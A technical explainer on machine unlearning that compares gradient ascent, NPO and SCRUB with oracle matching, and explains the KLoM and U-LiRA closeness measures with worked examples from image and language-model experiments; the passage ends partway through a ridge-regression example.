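# Unlearning by predicting the retrained model

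## What unlearning aims at, and how closeness to it is measured

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of some training data from a trained model. The term dates to 2015, when Cao and Yang described systems that could forget particular data quickly and completely. Privacy law motivated most of the early work. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a "right to be forgotten", and a company may receive a deletion request long after it has trained a model on the person's data. Developers have since found other uses for unlearning, such as removing data that turns out to be mislabelled, poisoned by an attacker or under copyright.

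The forget set contains the training examples whose effect unlearning should remove, and the retain set contains all the others. The retrained model, which many papers call the "oracle", is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. It is the standard of success because the forget set was not used to train it.

Retraining is therefore a perfectly good unlearning algorithm, but it is expensive. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. Requests also keep arriving, each with its own forget set, and each would require another training run. A developer can reduce the cost by splitting the data into separate shards beforehand, training one model per shard and combining their predictions. A deletion then requires retraining only the model whose shard held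 the example. But every shard has to be large enough to yield an accurate model, and if the forgotten examples are scattered over many shards, most of the saving disappears.

Approximate methods start from the existing model and change it with far less computation than training took. Some first estimate what the retrained model would output, then adjust the existing model towards that estimate. The main example is datamodel matching. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) introduced it, along with a way to measure how close the adjusted model comes to a retrained one.

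### The definition

Let S be the full training set, F the forget set and R the retain set. Write A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning algorithm. Exact unlearning requires, for every choice of F,

U(A(S), F) = A(R) in distribution.

Training involves chance, in the initial weights and in the order of the examples, so A(R) is a distribution over possible models rather than a single model. Exact unlearning must produce each kind of model with the same probability as retraining does, but it doesn't have to match the result of any particular retraining run.

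The approximate version allows some slack. An algorithm achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every F and every set O of possible models,

Pr[U(A(S), F) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) ∈ O] + δ

Pr[A(R) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(S), F) ∈ O] + δ

The definition requires any set of models to be about as likely to come out of unlearning as out of retraining. The number ε limits the ratio of the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference. With ε = 0.1, the ratio can reach about 1.105, a difference of about 10 per cent. When both are zero, the definition becomes the exact one. Its form comes from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much the result of a computation can reveal about any one person's record. It similarly guarantees that someone who inspects the unlearned model can infer little about the forget set that they could not also infer from a retrained model.

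Mathematicians have proved that certain fast algorithms meet this definition for simple models whose loss has a single lowest point. For large neural networks, the provable methods tend to reduce accuracy or require changes to how the developer trains the model, so researchers mostly test for closeness instead of proving it. When *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) applied the strict form of the test, with ε set to zero, every approximate method in the comparison failed, producing a distribution different from that of retraining.

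The definition concerns models, meaning their weights, but in practice nearly everyone compares outputs. Hayes and colleagues explain why. Swapping units inside a network changes its weights but not its function, so two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same thing. Two training runs on identical data also end at different weights by chance, and nobody can say how small a distance between weights would be small enough. Comparing outputs avoids most of these problems, but it is a weaker test. If two distributions of models are close, their outputs must be close too, but the converse doesn't hold. A model can match the retrained one on every input anyone has tried and still carry traces of the forget set in its weights.

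### Removing data and removing a capability

A model retrained without the forgotten examples may still handle them quite well. Georgiev, Park and colleagues, in a plain-language account of datamodel matching, imagine a developer who must remove the Harry Potter books from a language model. One sentence in the books has a character making telephone calls and shouting. Plenty of other texts contain similar sentences, so a model trained on everything except Harry Potter might well complete it correctly. An unlearning method that makes the model fail on that sentence would then not match the retrained model.

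How much unlearning an example should change the model depends on how far the model memorised it. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) measure memorisation with a score that Feldman proposed in 2020. The score is the probability that a model trained with the example predicts its label, minus that probability for a model trained without it. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, because a model would call that cat a chair only if it had trained on the example. An ordinary cat photograph among thousands scores near zero, so unlearning it should leave the model unchanged.

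Many people who ask for unlearning want a model to lose a whole subject or behaviour, rather than the influence of particular data. A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge about weapons, for example, can collect a sample of relevant documents but hardly ever a complete list. Triantafillou and colleagues call the removal of particular data "untraining" and would keep the word "unlearning" for the removal of a behaviour or concept. The two goals have different reference models. For removing a capability, the reference is a model retrained without any example of the behaviour, including examples missing from the forget set. If the forget set contains every example, the two goals coincide. If it is partial, they can differ greatly. Triantafillou and colleagues point to experiments by Goel and others on corrupted training data, in which methods built for data removal failed when the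 experimenters had identified only part of the corruption.

Conversely, if a useful skill depends on the forget set, the retrained model lacks that skill, and a faithful unlearning method must remove it too. *Position* (2026), a paper on the loose use of the term "unlearning" for language models, accepts this consequence and classes any method that keeps the skill as suppression or editing, even if the method is useful. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) also distinguishes removing the influence of training data on a model's parameters from suppressing information in its outputs.

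Datamodel matching aims to remove data. A model that perfectly matches the retrained model can do whatever the retrained model can do, so if the retain set is enough to teach a dangerous skill, a perfect match will preserve that skill.

### Scores, margins and divergence

A classifier assigns each class a raw score, the logit. To get probabilities it exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum. A language model does the same with tokens, the words and pieces of words it could produce next, in place of classes. The margin condenses the logits into one number. For an input whose correct class is y, with logits z, Rinberg, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Unlearn-Bench*, define it as

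margin = z(y) − log Σ exp(z(k)), with the sum over all classes k other than y.

Suppose there are three classes, with a logit of 5 for the correct one and 2 and 1 for the others. The margin is 5 − ln(e² + e¹) ≈ 2.69, which gives the correct class a probability of about 0.94. In general the margin is the logarithm of the odds on the correct answer, so a margin of zero means a probability of 0.5. The margin doesn't show how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. This is a modest loss with ten image classes but a larger one with tens of thousands of possible next tokens, because what a language model writes in place of a forgotten fact may matter as much as whether it still gives the fact.

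To compare two distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes, a common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) · log(P(i) / Q(i)).

KL(P ‖ Q) is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that are common under P. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The order of the arguments matters. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.51 nats and KL(Q ‖ P) is 0.37 nats.

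### Fine-tuning, distillation and data attribution

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model, usually for a short time and on a small amount of data. It computes a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Because fine-tuning starts from a working model, it takes a small fraction of the computation used in the original training. Most approximate unlearning methods for neural networks are some form of fine-tuning, and they differ mainly in the loss they use.

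In distillation, a student model is trained to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. Hinton's 2015 work made the technique well known, and it is often used to transfer the behaviour of a large model, or of several models together, to a smaller one. Training the student requires the teacher's outputs on a set of inputs, but not its weights. Georgiev and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model towards the outputs of a retrained one is distillation in which the student, unusually, has already been trained on the full training set and needs only a slight correction.

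Data attribution traces a model's outputs back to its training examples. Predictive data attribution estimates, for example, what the model would output on one photograph if a hundred others had been missing from the training set. An unlearning method that needs the retrained model's outputs can estimate them this way without retraining for each request. The predictor for a given input is called a datamodel, and in the simplest case it is a weighted sum over the training examples.

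### KLoM: comparing a hundred models with a hundred

Georgiev and colleagues measure closeness with the KL divergence of margins, KLoM for short. For one forget set the procedure runs as follows.

1. Train 100 models from scratch on the retain set.
2. Train 100 models on the full training set, and apply the unlearning algorithm to each.
3. Take one input and record its margin under all 200 models. Clip margins outside the range from −100 to 100, since some methods produce enormous values.
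4. Sort the margins of the retrained models into a histogram with 20 bins, and do the same for the unlearned models. Where one histogram has an empty bin and the other does not, set the empty bin to 0.00001.
5. Compute the KL divergence, with the retrained histogram as P and the unlearned one as Q.

This gives one score per input. The experimenter scores every input in the forget set, the retain set and a validation set that neither group of models has trained on, then reports the average and 95th percentile for each set. The 95th percentile, which only the worst 5% of inputs exceed, reveals methods that do well on most examples but badly on a few. Rinberg and colleagues expect a model that has had no unlearning to score well on the retain and validation sets, so only the forget set can detect it. The other two sets are still needed to check whether a method has damaged the model.

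The floor of 0.00001 limits how high the score can go. If the two histograms do not overlap and all the retrained margins fall into a single bin, then P is 1 and Q is 0.00001 in that bin, and the divergence is ln(1/0.00001) = ln(100,000) ≈ 11.5. The other bins add almost nothing. If the retrained margins are spread evenly over four bins, the score falls by ln 4, to about 10.1, even though the histograms still do not overlap. This is why published scores stop near 12, and why a score close to that ceiling shows that the distributions have separated but not how far apart they are.

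The score can look good even when an algorithm often fails. Suppose an unlearning algorithm works perfectly in half of its 100 runs and ruins the model in the other half. On an input whose retrained margins all fall in one bin, Q is still 0.5 in that bin, so the score is only ln 2 ≈ 0.69. KL divergence in this direction penalizes an algorithm for failing to produce the margins that retrained models produce, but hardly penalizes it for producing other margins as well. Partly for such reasons, *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) instead uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded relative of KL, for a different test of unlearning.

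Scores also depend on the binning and on the number of models. Twenty bins spread evenly over the whole clipping range would each be ten units wide, so a model 50 per cent sure of the right answer could share a bin with one 99.99 per cent sure. Bins fitted to the margins that occur would separate them. One model that lands in an otherwise empty bin adds about 0.07 to the score if it is one of a hundred, and about 0.9 if it is one of ten. Rinberg and colleagues tried group sizes from 2 to 100 and judged 100 sufficient. *Ascent Fails to Forget*, a 2025 study of gradient-ascent methods, also compared 100 models with 100, but *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) used ten bins and N = 10, so its scores are not comparable with theirs.

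### U-LiRA, the earlier test

Before KLoM, the most demanding test was U-LiRA, which Hayes and colleagues adapted from a membership inference attack, a procedure for guessing from a model's output whether a given example was in its training data. The attacker trains many stand-in models and collects two groups of outputs for one example. One group comes from models that learned the example and then unlearned it, and the other from models that never trained on it. The attacker fits a bell curve to each group, then guesses that the tested model belongs to the group whose curve makes its output more likely. When the test uses equal numbers of forgotten and unseen examples, 50 per cent accuracy is no better than chance.

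Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and unlearned 40 forget sets from each, producing 10,240 unlearned models. Earlier attacks applied one rule to all examples. Such an attack scored over 78 per cent before unlearning and below 55 per cent after the best unlearning methods, which therefore appeared to give good protection. An attack that used separate curves for each example was much stronger, and it showed that many of the supposedly unlearned models were easy to tell from retrained ones. KLoM also treats each example separately.

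U-LiRA has no fixed standard for how a good model behaves. Georgiev and colleagues describe an unlearning method that replaces the model with a constant, so that the margin is always, for example, 7. Every output then sits at the peak of the "unlearned" curve, and the attacker guesses "unlearned" every time. That is right for all the forgotten examples and wrong for all the unseen ones, so the attacker's accuracy is 50 per cent, which is the best possible result for the unlearning method even though the model is useless. Under KLoM the same model gets close to the worst possible score on every input where retrained models give some other margin. The researchers found a similar problem with gradient ascent, a practical unlearning method. When they set its learning rate too high, U-LiRA came close to 50 per cent while validation accuracy dropped by about 20 per cent. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall,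 Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) makes a related point about membership attacks, that an unlearned model's attack score should match that of a model that never had the forget set, rather than be as low as possible.

U-LiRA has two advantages over KLoM. It needs no bins because it assumes bell curves, an assumption Georgiev and colleagues found reasonable but imperfect. It also evaluates models one at a time and then averages the results, whereas KLoM pools a hundred models. This matters because a developer who has to honour a deletion request will release only one model. However, KLoM needs only about 100 unlearning runs, while U-LiRA generally needs around 2,000. KLoM also holds the forget set fixed, so it detects effects that appear only when particular examples, such as near-identical photographs, occur together. U-LiRA's random forget sets tend to blur these effects.

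Rinberg and colleagues propose a token-by-token version for language models. It feeds each model the true text up to some point, takes the margin of the true next token, compares the histograms at that position and averages over all positions. Retraining is again the obstacle, since most laboratories could not afford a hundred retrained language models for every forget set, and with only a few it is hard to distinguish failed unlearning from chance differences between training runs.

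## Gradient ascent: why the loss overshoots and text turns to gibberish

Ordinary training uses gradient descent to lower the loss. Gradient ascent moves the weights in the opposite direction to raise the loss on the forget set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reasoning that if training lowered the loss on these examples, raising it should roughly undo the training. But ascent is not a true inverse of training, as the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out. Training reached the final weights through many steps, each calculated at different weights and mixed with steps for other examples. Ascent instead calculates new steps starting from those final weights.

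Developers use ascent anyway, because further training on the retain set alone does little. Georgiev and colleagues note that if a model's loss has a single lowest point, descent on the retain set eventually leads to the retrained model. But a large neural network has already fitted the retain set, so more training on it hardly changes the network's answers on the forget set. Most methods therefore change those answers by raising the loss on the forget set.

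### The missing targets problem

Unlearning should raise the loss on each forgotten example to the retrained model's loss on that example, and no further. Nobody knows this value without retraining, and it differs from one example to the next. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem. The loss should rise steeply on a memorised example, such as the cat labelled "chair", and barely on one with many similar examples in the retain set. The loss should also rise on some retain-set examples if the forget set contains very similar ones.

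Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, found a similar spread in a language model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and then tried to unlearn a tenth of the set. The retrained model's likelihoods for the forgotten answers varied widely. They also scored each model's answers by ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the correct answer's words that the model reproduces in the right order. On the forgotten questions, the original model scored 0.91 and the retrained model scored 0.38.

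A second experiment was the same except that the retain set included 400 paraphrases of forgotten examples, which raised the retrained model's score to 0.56. Matching the retrained model now required less forgetting, but gradient ascent took the score to almost zero in both experiments. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set forgot far too little in the first experiment, scoring 0.77, but its score of 0.60 in the second was close to the retrained model's.

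Examples also reach their target losses at different times, as Hayes and colleagues observed for several unlearning algorithms, so any single stopping point leaves some examples short of their targets and takes others past them. Overshooting can also reveal which data was forgotten, because noticeably poor performance on an example can show that the model has unlearned it (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*).

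### SCRUB on CIFAR-10

Kurmanji and colleagues introduced SCRUB, which Georgiev and colleagues took as the strongest earlier method to compare with their own. SCRUB keeps a frozen copy of the trained model as a teacher and fine-tunes a second copy, the student. Let d(x) be the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's class probabilities on input x, with the teacher's as the first argument. SCRUB minimises

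α · (mean of d(x) over R) + γ · (mean loss over R) − (mean of d(x) over F),

where the experimenter chooses α and γ. The first two terms keep the student close to the teacher and accurate on the retain set. The third drives it away from the teacher on the forget set. These aims interfere with each other, and the loss oscillated when Kurmanji and colleagues pursued them together. SCRUB therefore alternates between a pass over the forget set and a pass over the retain set, and finishes with extra passes over the retain set to repair any damage.

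The retrained model doesn't appear in the formula. Any increase in d(x) on the forget set lowers the third term, whether or not it brings the student closer to the retrained model.

For each photograph, Georgiev and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the outputs of the retrained models. As SCRUB ran, they averaged the outputs of the unlearned models and calculated how likely that average was under the curve. This likelihood rises as the unlearned models approach the retrained ones and falls if they go past. For many forgotten photographs, it rose and then fell before the run ended, and the timing of the peak varied between photographs. The learning rate was also hard to set. On one forget set of 100 similar photographs, the rates that gave even tolerable results spanned less than a factor of ten.

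The damage can extend to the whole model. Georgiev and colleagues measured accuracy after unlearning nine forget sets, some random and some made up of related photographs, such as dogs facing the same way. Five of them show the range:

| Forget set | Gradient ascent | SCRUB | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (random) | 88.25% | 87.55% | 88.25% |
| 5 (100 related photographs) | 88.07% | 81.99% | 88.51% |
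| 6 (two related groups of 250) | 84.20% | 85.65% | 88.42% |
| 8 (100 related photographs) | 88.30% | 81.62% | 88.43% |
| 9 (two related groups of 250) | 10.92% | 85.36% | 88.46% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so 10.92 per cent accuracy is little better than guessing. On the three forget sets of only ten photographs, both methods stayed within one percentage point of retraining's accuracy. These figures depend on the settings: for each method and forget set, the researchers used those with the best KLoM score on the worst 1 per cent of forgotten examples, without regard to accuracy. Gentler settings might have preserved accuracy on set 9 but would have matched retraining less closely on those examples.

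Overshooting also occurs in a model simple enough to have one correct answer. Georgiev and colleagues fitted a linear model to 100 synthetic data points, then unlearned five of them by combining gradient ascent on those five with descent on the rest. The weights first moved quickly towards those of the retrained model, then passed them and diverged. Here a developer can stop when the gradient on the retain set becomes small, but the researchers saw no obvious way to apply that rule to neural networks.

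### One next-token prediction

Gradient ascent can push the loss past that of a retrained model because its objective improves whenever the loss rises. Suppose a sentence to be forgotten continues with a particular name, to which the trained model gives probability 0.9. The loss on that token is −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats. A retrained model gives the name probability 0.2, a loss of 1.61 nats, so unlearning should stop there. But the ascent objective keeps improving beyond 1.61. The loss reaches 13.8 nats at probability 0.000001 and has no upper limit.

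The steps also don't get smaller as the model forgets. If p is the probability of the true token and z its logit, the derivative of −ln p with respect to z is −(1 − p). Ascent therefore pushes the logit down with a force of 1 − p, which grows as p falls and then stays near its maximum of 1. The force is 0.1 at the start, 0.8 when p reaches the retrained model's probability, and almost exactly 1 when p is one in a million. Ordinary training pushes the logit up with the same force, which fades as the model becomes confident.

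The loss also depends only on the true token's probability, so it doesn't determine which tokens should receive the 0.7 that the name has to lose. The retrained model might give most of it to other names that suit the sentence. Ascent raises every other token's logit, with a gradient equal to that token's current probability, so the trained model's second and third choices gain first. Some of these may express the same fact in other words, a risk that *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* raises for any method that suppresses one particular response.

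For a single token, this would only replace one name with another. But a real forget set contains thousands of tokens, including "the", "is" and the commas, and ascent lowers the probability of all of them. The same weights also produce text on every other subject. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) measured the effects of ascent steps and found that the harm to other data was at least as large as the intended forgetting. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that ascent can raise the loss either by lowering the true token's logit or by raising the logits of other tokens. Raising the logit of one irrelevant token everywhere would increase the loss on almost the whole forget set, which may be why collapsed models often repeat a single word.

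### Collapse in language models

Zhang and colleagues called the result catastrophic collapse. They ran ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat to remove 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the fictional authors in TOFU. They scored the model's general ability and used a statistical test to check whether its answers on the forget set differed detectably from a retrained model's. For 1 per cent, the match was best at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated sharply. For the larger forget sets, the match improved for a while but never passed the test. The general ability score quickly fell to zero, and the model wrote gibberish.

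Newer measurements show the same failure. Lu and colleagues found that after gradient ascent, all the answers to TOFU's forgotten questions were gibberish, compared with 45 per cent after SCRUB and none from the original and retrained models. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports that under plain ascent, the loss on the retain set exploded within tens of steps and the score for general ability fell to 0.000. It excludes the method from its main comparison because ascent never reaches a stable final model.

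An example from Lu and colleagues shows how a loss of this kind can favour nonsense. The models were asked which book most clearly showed an invented author's family background. The retrained model made up a plausible title, "The X-Ray of Shadows", and a collapsed model wrote "keen" over and over. Under the original model, the log-likelihood was −0.007 for that model's own answer, −1.00 for the invented title and −1.50 for the repeated word. Minimising this likelihood would therefore favour "keen keen keen" over the retrained model's answer.

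### Slower forgetting, without a target

Plain ascent is the crudest version of the method, and its defenders can point to several repairs. Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization, or NPO. If p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the forgotten answer and p is its current probability, the NPO loss is

(2/β) · ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where β is a positive setting. This loss can't fall below zero, whereas the quantity that ascent minimises, ln p, has no lower limit. The NPO gradient equals the ascent gradient multiplied by 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β), a weight that shrinks as the answer becomes unlikely. In a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that ascent moves away from the starting weights in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO does so only in proportion to its logarithm.

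With β = 1, the weight in the name example is 1 at the start, 0.36 at the retrained model's probability of 0.2, and about 0.000002 at one in a million. NPO therefore slows down mostly after it has passed the retrained model's probability. At 0.2, the force on the logit is 0.36 × 0.8 ≈ 0.29, nearly three times its starting value. The weight depends only on the current and original models, so the slowdown would come at the same point if the retrained model's probability were 0.6 or 0.01. Smaller values of β make NPO behave more like plain ascent.

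A second repair adds a retain term, which is ordinary training on the retain set alongside the forgetting. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, NPO with a retain term was the only method to pass their test after forgetting 10 per cent of TOFU while largely preserving general ability. It gave fluent but wrong answers to the forgotten questions. With a much heavier retain term, it passed even after forgetting 90 per cent. However, the test compares whole distributions of scores, so errors in opposite directions on different questions can partly cancel.

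Lu and colleagues' results are less favourable. Ascent with a retain term produced no gibberish and scored 0.42 on the forgotten questions, close to the retrained model's 0.38. But it scored only 0.60 on the retained questions, against the retrained model's 0.92. NPO still wrote gibberish 24 per cent of the time. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* explains that a retain term can hold the model at a point where it balances the forgetting term. That point depends on the relative strength of the two terms and need not match the retrained model.

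Developers can also choose a replacement answer, which specifies where the lost probability should go. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) adds "safe" answers to redirect the ascent, and other methods train the model to reply "I don't know". Training the model to reply this way produced no gibberish in Lu and colleagues' tests, but it scored 0.03 on the forgotten questions, much further from the retrained model's score than ascent with a retain term. Lu and colleagues' own method uses reinforcement learning to lower a classifier's estimate of how likely it is that a response derives from the forgotten data. Ideally this estimate should be zero for every forgotten example, so the method needs no separate target for each. It reduced gibberish to 4 per cent and scored 0.41 on the forgotten questions and 0.80 on the retained ones, although it relies on the classifier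 being right.

Overshooting is acceptable for some purposes. Kurmanji and colleagues argue that a developer who wants to remove a harmful bias should seek the highest possible error on the forget set, since the model should never give those answers. For privacy, they recommend a form of early stopping they call rewinding. SCRUB saves a copy of the model after every epoch. At the end, the developer measures the final model's error on unseen examples of the same kind as the forget set, then goes back to the copy whose error on the forget set is closest to it.

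Rewinding estimates a target, but only as one average over the whole forget set. A copy with the right average can still have forgotten some examples too much and others too little. Zhang and colleagues found that the best time to stop ascent varied between tasks with no discernible pattern. Hayes and colleagues tried a simple way to choose separate stopping points for different examples, but it didn't improve privacy.

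## Oracle matching: fine-tuning towards a real retrained model's outputs

Gradient ascent and its variants overshoot because the developer doesn't know what output each forgotten example should end up with. Georgiev and colleagues considered a hypothetical developer who can't access the retrained model's weights but can look up its outputs on any training example. They asked whether fine-tuning the existing model towards those outputs would make it closely match the retrained model, and whether this would take much less compute than retraining.

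Oracle matching is circular as a practical method, because someone must already have retrained a model to supply the outputs. But it tests whether fine-tuning can reach the true targets, separately from how to find them. If it couldn't, predicting the targets would be pointless. This question was already central to an earlier version of the work, *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching*, and the answer wasn't obvious, because a model might learn to reproduce the targets on the fine-tuning examples and behave as before on all the others.

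### The algorithm

Georgiev and colleagues call the procedure oracle matching. It starts from the trained model and requires the retrained model's logits t(x) for each example x it uses.

1. Draw a random sample from the retain set and add the whole forget set to it.
2. Go through this mixture in small batches. For each example, compute the model's current logits f(x) and the loss ‖f(x) − t(x)‖², which is the sum of the squared differences over all classes.
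3. After each batch, move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Repeat from step 1 for a fixed number of epochs, between one and eight in the experiments.

Oracle matching ignores the training labels and uses the same loss function for forgotten and retained examples. The examples differ only in how far their targets are from the model's current outputs. This gap is large for memorised forgotten examples but small for most retained ones, which mainly keep the model from changing. If the retrained model still handles a forgotten example well, the target is close to the current output, and the algorithm barely changes that output. If a retained photograph has near-duplicates in the forget set, its target already includes any drop in performance that retraining would cause.

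Every class has its own target logit, so oracle matching, unlike gradient ascent, also specifies how the lost probability should be distributed among the other classes. Matching logits is slightly stricter than matching probabilities, because adding the same number to all of a model's logits changes the loss but not the probabilities.

Two retraining runs give slightly different logits for the same photograph, so the targets have to vary from one unlearned model to the next to reproduce that spread. If a hundred models all matched the outputs of one retrained model perfectly, their margins on the photograph would fall into a single histogram bin, and KLoM would penalise them for lacking the spread of real retraining.

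### Why matching stops at the target

The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is 2(f − t), twice the remaining gap. In the earlier example, a trained language model gives a name probability 0.9 and a retrained one gives it 0.2. The corresponding margins are ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 and ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39. Suppose for simplicity that matching acts directly on the margin. The derivative is then 7.17 at the start, and the updates lower the margin. The derivative halves when the margin has covered half the distance and reaches zero at −1.39. If a step overshoots to −2, the derivative becomes −1.23 and the next update raises the margin. With gradient ascent, by contrast, the gradient that lowers the margin grows as the name's probability falls.

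In a network, the gradient on the weights is the vector of gaps multiplied by the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. When the logits equal the targets on every example, this gradient is zero and further training changes nothing. Examples may still approach their targets at different speeds, but the developer no longer needs a stopping point that suits all of them, because an example that reaches its target early stays close to it while the others continue to approach theirs.

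An output can still temporarily overshoot its target, either because a step is too large or because a step that improves the match on one photograph disturbs another. The loss on the affected photograph then rises, and later steps correct it. Under gradient ascent, the same overshoot would improve the objective.

### Twelve forget sets

Georgiev and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of image classifier. They trained ResNet-9, a small network, for 24 epochs on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18, a larger network, for 25 epochs on Living-17, a subset of ImageNet photographs in which each broad class of living things combines several of the original classes. They chose nine forget sets from CIFAR-10 and three from Living-17.

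| Dataset | Forget sets | How the researchers chose them | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1, 2, 3 | At random | 10, 100, 500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4, 5, 6 | By the first principal component | 10, 100, 250 + 250 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7, 8, 9 | By the second principal component | 10, 100, 250 + 250 |
| Living-17 | 1 | At random | 500 |
| Living-17 | 2, 3 | From a single original ImageNet class | 200 each |

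The paper gives the size of the third random set as 500 in one place and 1,000 in another.

The researchers looked for related photographs in CIFAR-10 by estimating how much each training photograph affects the model's output on every other one, which gave a 50,000 by 50,000 matrix. They computed the matrix's leading principal components, the directions along which its rows vary most. Photographs with high scores on the same component have similar patterns of influence. Sets 4 and 5 contain the highest scorers on the first component, and set 6 combines the 250 highest with the 250 lowest. Sets 7 to 9 were chosen the same way, using the second component.

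Georgiev and colleagues consider the related sets more interesting in practice and expect them to be harder to unlearn than the entire classes that earlier work often removed. When a developer removes 100 unrelated photographs, most of them still have similar photographs in the retain set, and the outputs change mainly on photographs the model had memorised. Removing 100 related photographs also removes many of the photographs most similar to each one, so the retrained model's outputs can fall much further, including on retained photographs that resemble the forgotten ones.

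### Cost and closeness

On both datasets, oracle matching brought the models close to the retrained distribution on the forget, retain and validation sets. Its KLoM scores were much better than those of gradient ascent, gradient descent on the retain set, and SCRUB. Some of these earlier methods often did worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged.

The fine-tuning took less than 5 per cent of the computation of full retraining. In one setting, eight epochs of fine-tuning on 100 forgotten and 2,000 retained photographs process 16,800 photographs. That is roughly 1.4 per cent of the 1.2 million or so processed when training from scratch for 24 epochs. These figures exclude the computation used to train the retrained models that supplied the targets.

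A developer could also save computation by retraining from scratch and stopping early. Georgiev and colleagues found that this took more than 60 per cent of the full retraining time to do as well as oracle matching on the forget set. A partly trained model was never trained on the forgotten photographs, but its margins still differ from those of a fully trained model, and KLoM measures that difference too.

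Much of the saving comes from the small retain sample. The researchers tried samples of 1, 4, 20 and 80 per cent of the dataset, and 4 per cent was enough to bring most retained photographs close to the retrained model's outputs, including those outside the sample. For a forget set of 100 photographs, this means 20 retained photographs for each forgotten one. A larger sample isn't always better, because the match on forgotten photographs improved as their share of the mixture rose. The published algorithm draws a new retain sample in every epoch. If the experiments did the same, eight epochs at 4 per cent would have used targets for about 28 per cent of the dataset in total.

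The comparison was fair to the earlier methods. Georgiev and colleagues tuned each one separately for every forget set. For oracle matching, they fixed the settings after an initial search and then varied only the number of epochs and the size of the retain sample.

They also repeated the bell-curve test that had shown SCRUB's overshooting. With oracle matching, photographs still approached their targets at different rates, but they generally stayed there once they arrived. A forgotten photograph only rarely finished with a clearly worse match than it had reached earlier.

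Oracle matching also tolerated a much wider range of learning rates than SCRUB. The test used set 5 and counted a learning rate as workable if at least 85 per cent of photographs in each group scored below 6 on KLoM. That threshold was arbitrary and lenient, since scores stop near 12. The researchers chose the 85th percentile because SCRUB never did well at higher ones, which made the learning rate's effect hard to see there. A wide range matters because a developer with no retrained models must choose a learning rate without being able to measure KLoM.

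Georgiev and colleagues infer from these results that each trained model has another model near it in weight space whose outputs resemble those of a retrained model, and that a short round of fine-tuning can find it. Their evidence concerns only outputs. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that language models with nearly the same outputs as a retrained model could still lack its resistance to relearning.

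### The mismatch on retained photographs

After oracle matching, the model's outputs on the worst-scoring retained and validation photographs still differed noticeably from the retrained distribution, and the mismatch was largest on the retain set. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning partly undoes overfitting. An overfitted network gives its training photographs higher margins than it would give similar photographs it hadn't seen. The retrained model also has these inflated margins on the retain set, so a faithful match has to preserve them. But the fine-tuning supplies targets for only a sample of that set, so changes to the weights can disturb the inflated margins of the remaining photographs, with no targets to restore them.

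The mismatch was more severe on Living-17, and Georgiev and colleagues used that dataset to test the explanation. Following earlier work on unlearning, they had trained all their models without data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips photographs during training so that the network can't simply memorise them. When they trained new models with augmentation, the models overfitted much less. They then applied oracle matching without retuning its settings for the new models, and the 95th percentile of KLoM on the retain set fell from 2.88 to 0.62.

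This is good evidence for the explanation, although augmentation changes more about a network than its degree of overfitting. It also suggests that the original experiments understate the method's performance on models trained in the usual way, since most developers of image classifiers use augmentation. However, owners of models that have memorised a great deal are also likely to receive deletion requests, and the mismatch would be larger for those models.

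### A linear example with two inputs

The image experiments don't separate the benefit of knowing when to stop from any other benefit of having targets. Georgiev and colleagues therefore turned to ridge regression, which fits a vector of weights θ to inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ by minimising

Σ(θ · xᵢ − yᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖².

The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. This objective has a single lowest point, so there is exactly one retrained model, θ*. Plain gradient descent on the retain set eventually reaches it without any targets.

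A small example has two inputs, a retained input (1, 0) and a forgotten input (0, 1) with label 1. The model's prediction on the forgotten input is its second weight, θ₂. Let λ be 0.01 and the step size 0.25. Training on both examples minimises (θ₂ − 1)² + 0.01θ₂², so θ₂ is 1/1.01 ≈ 0.990. After retraining without the forgotten example, only the penalty acts on θ₂, so its target is 0. The first weight is the same in both models, so it never needs to change.

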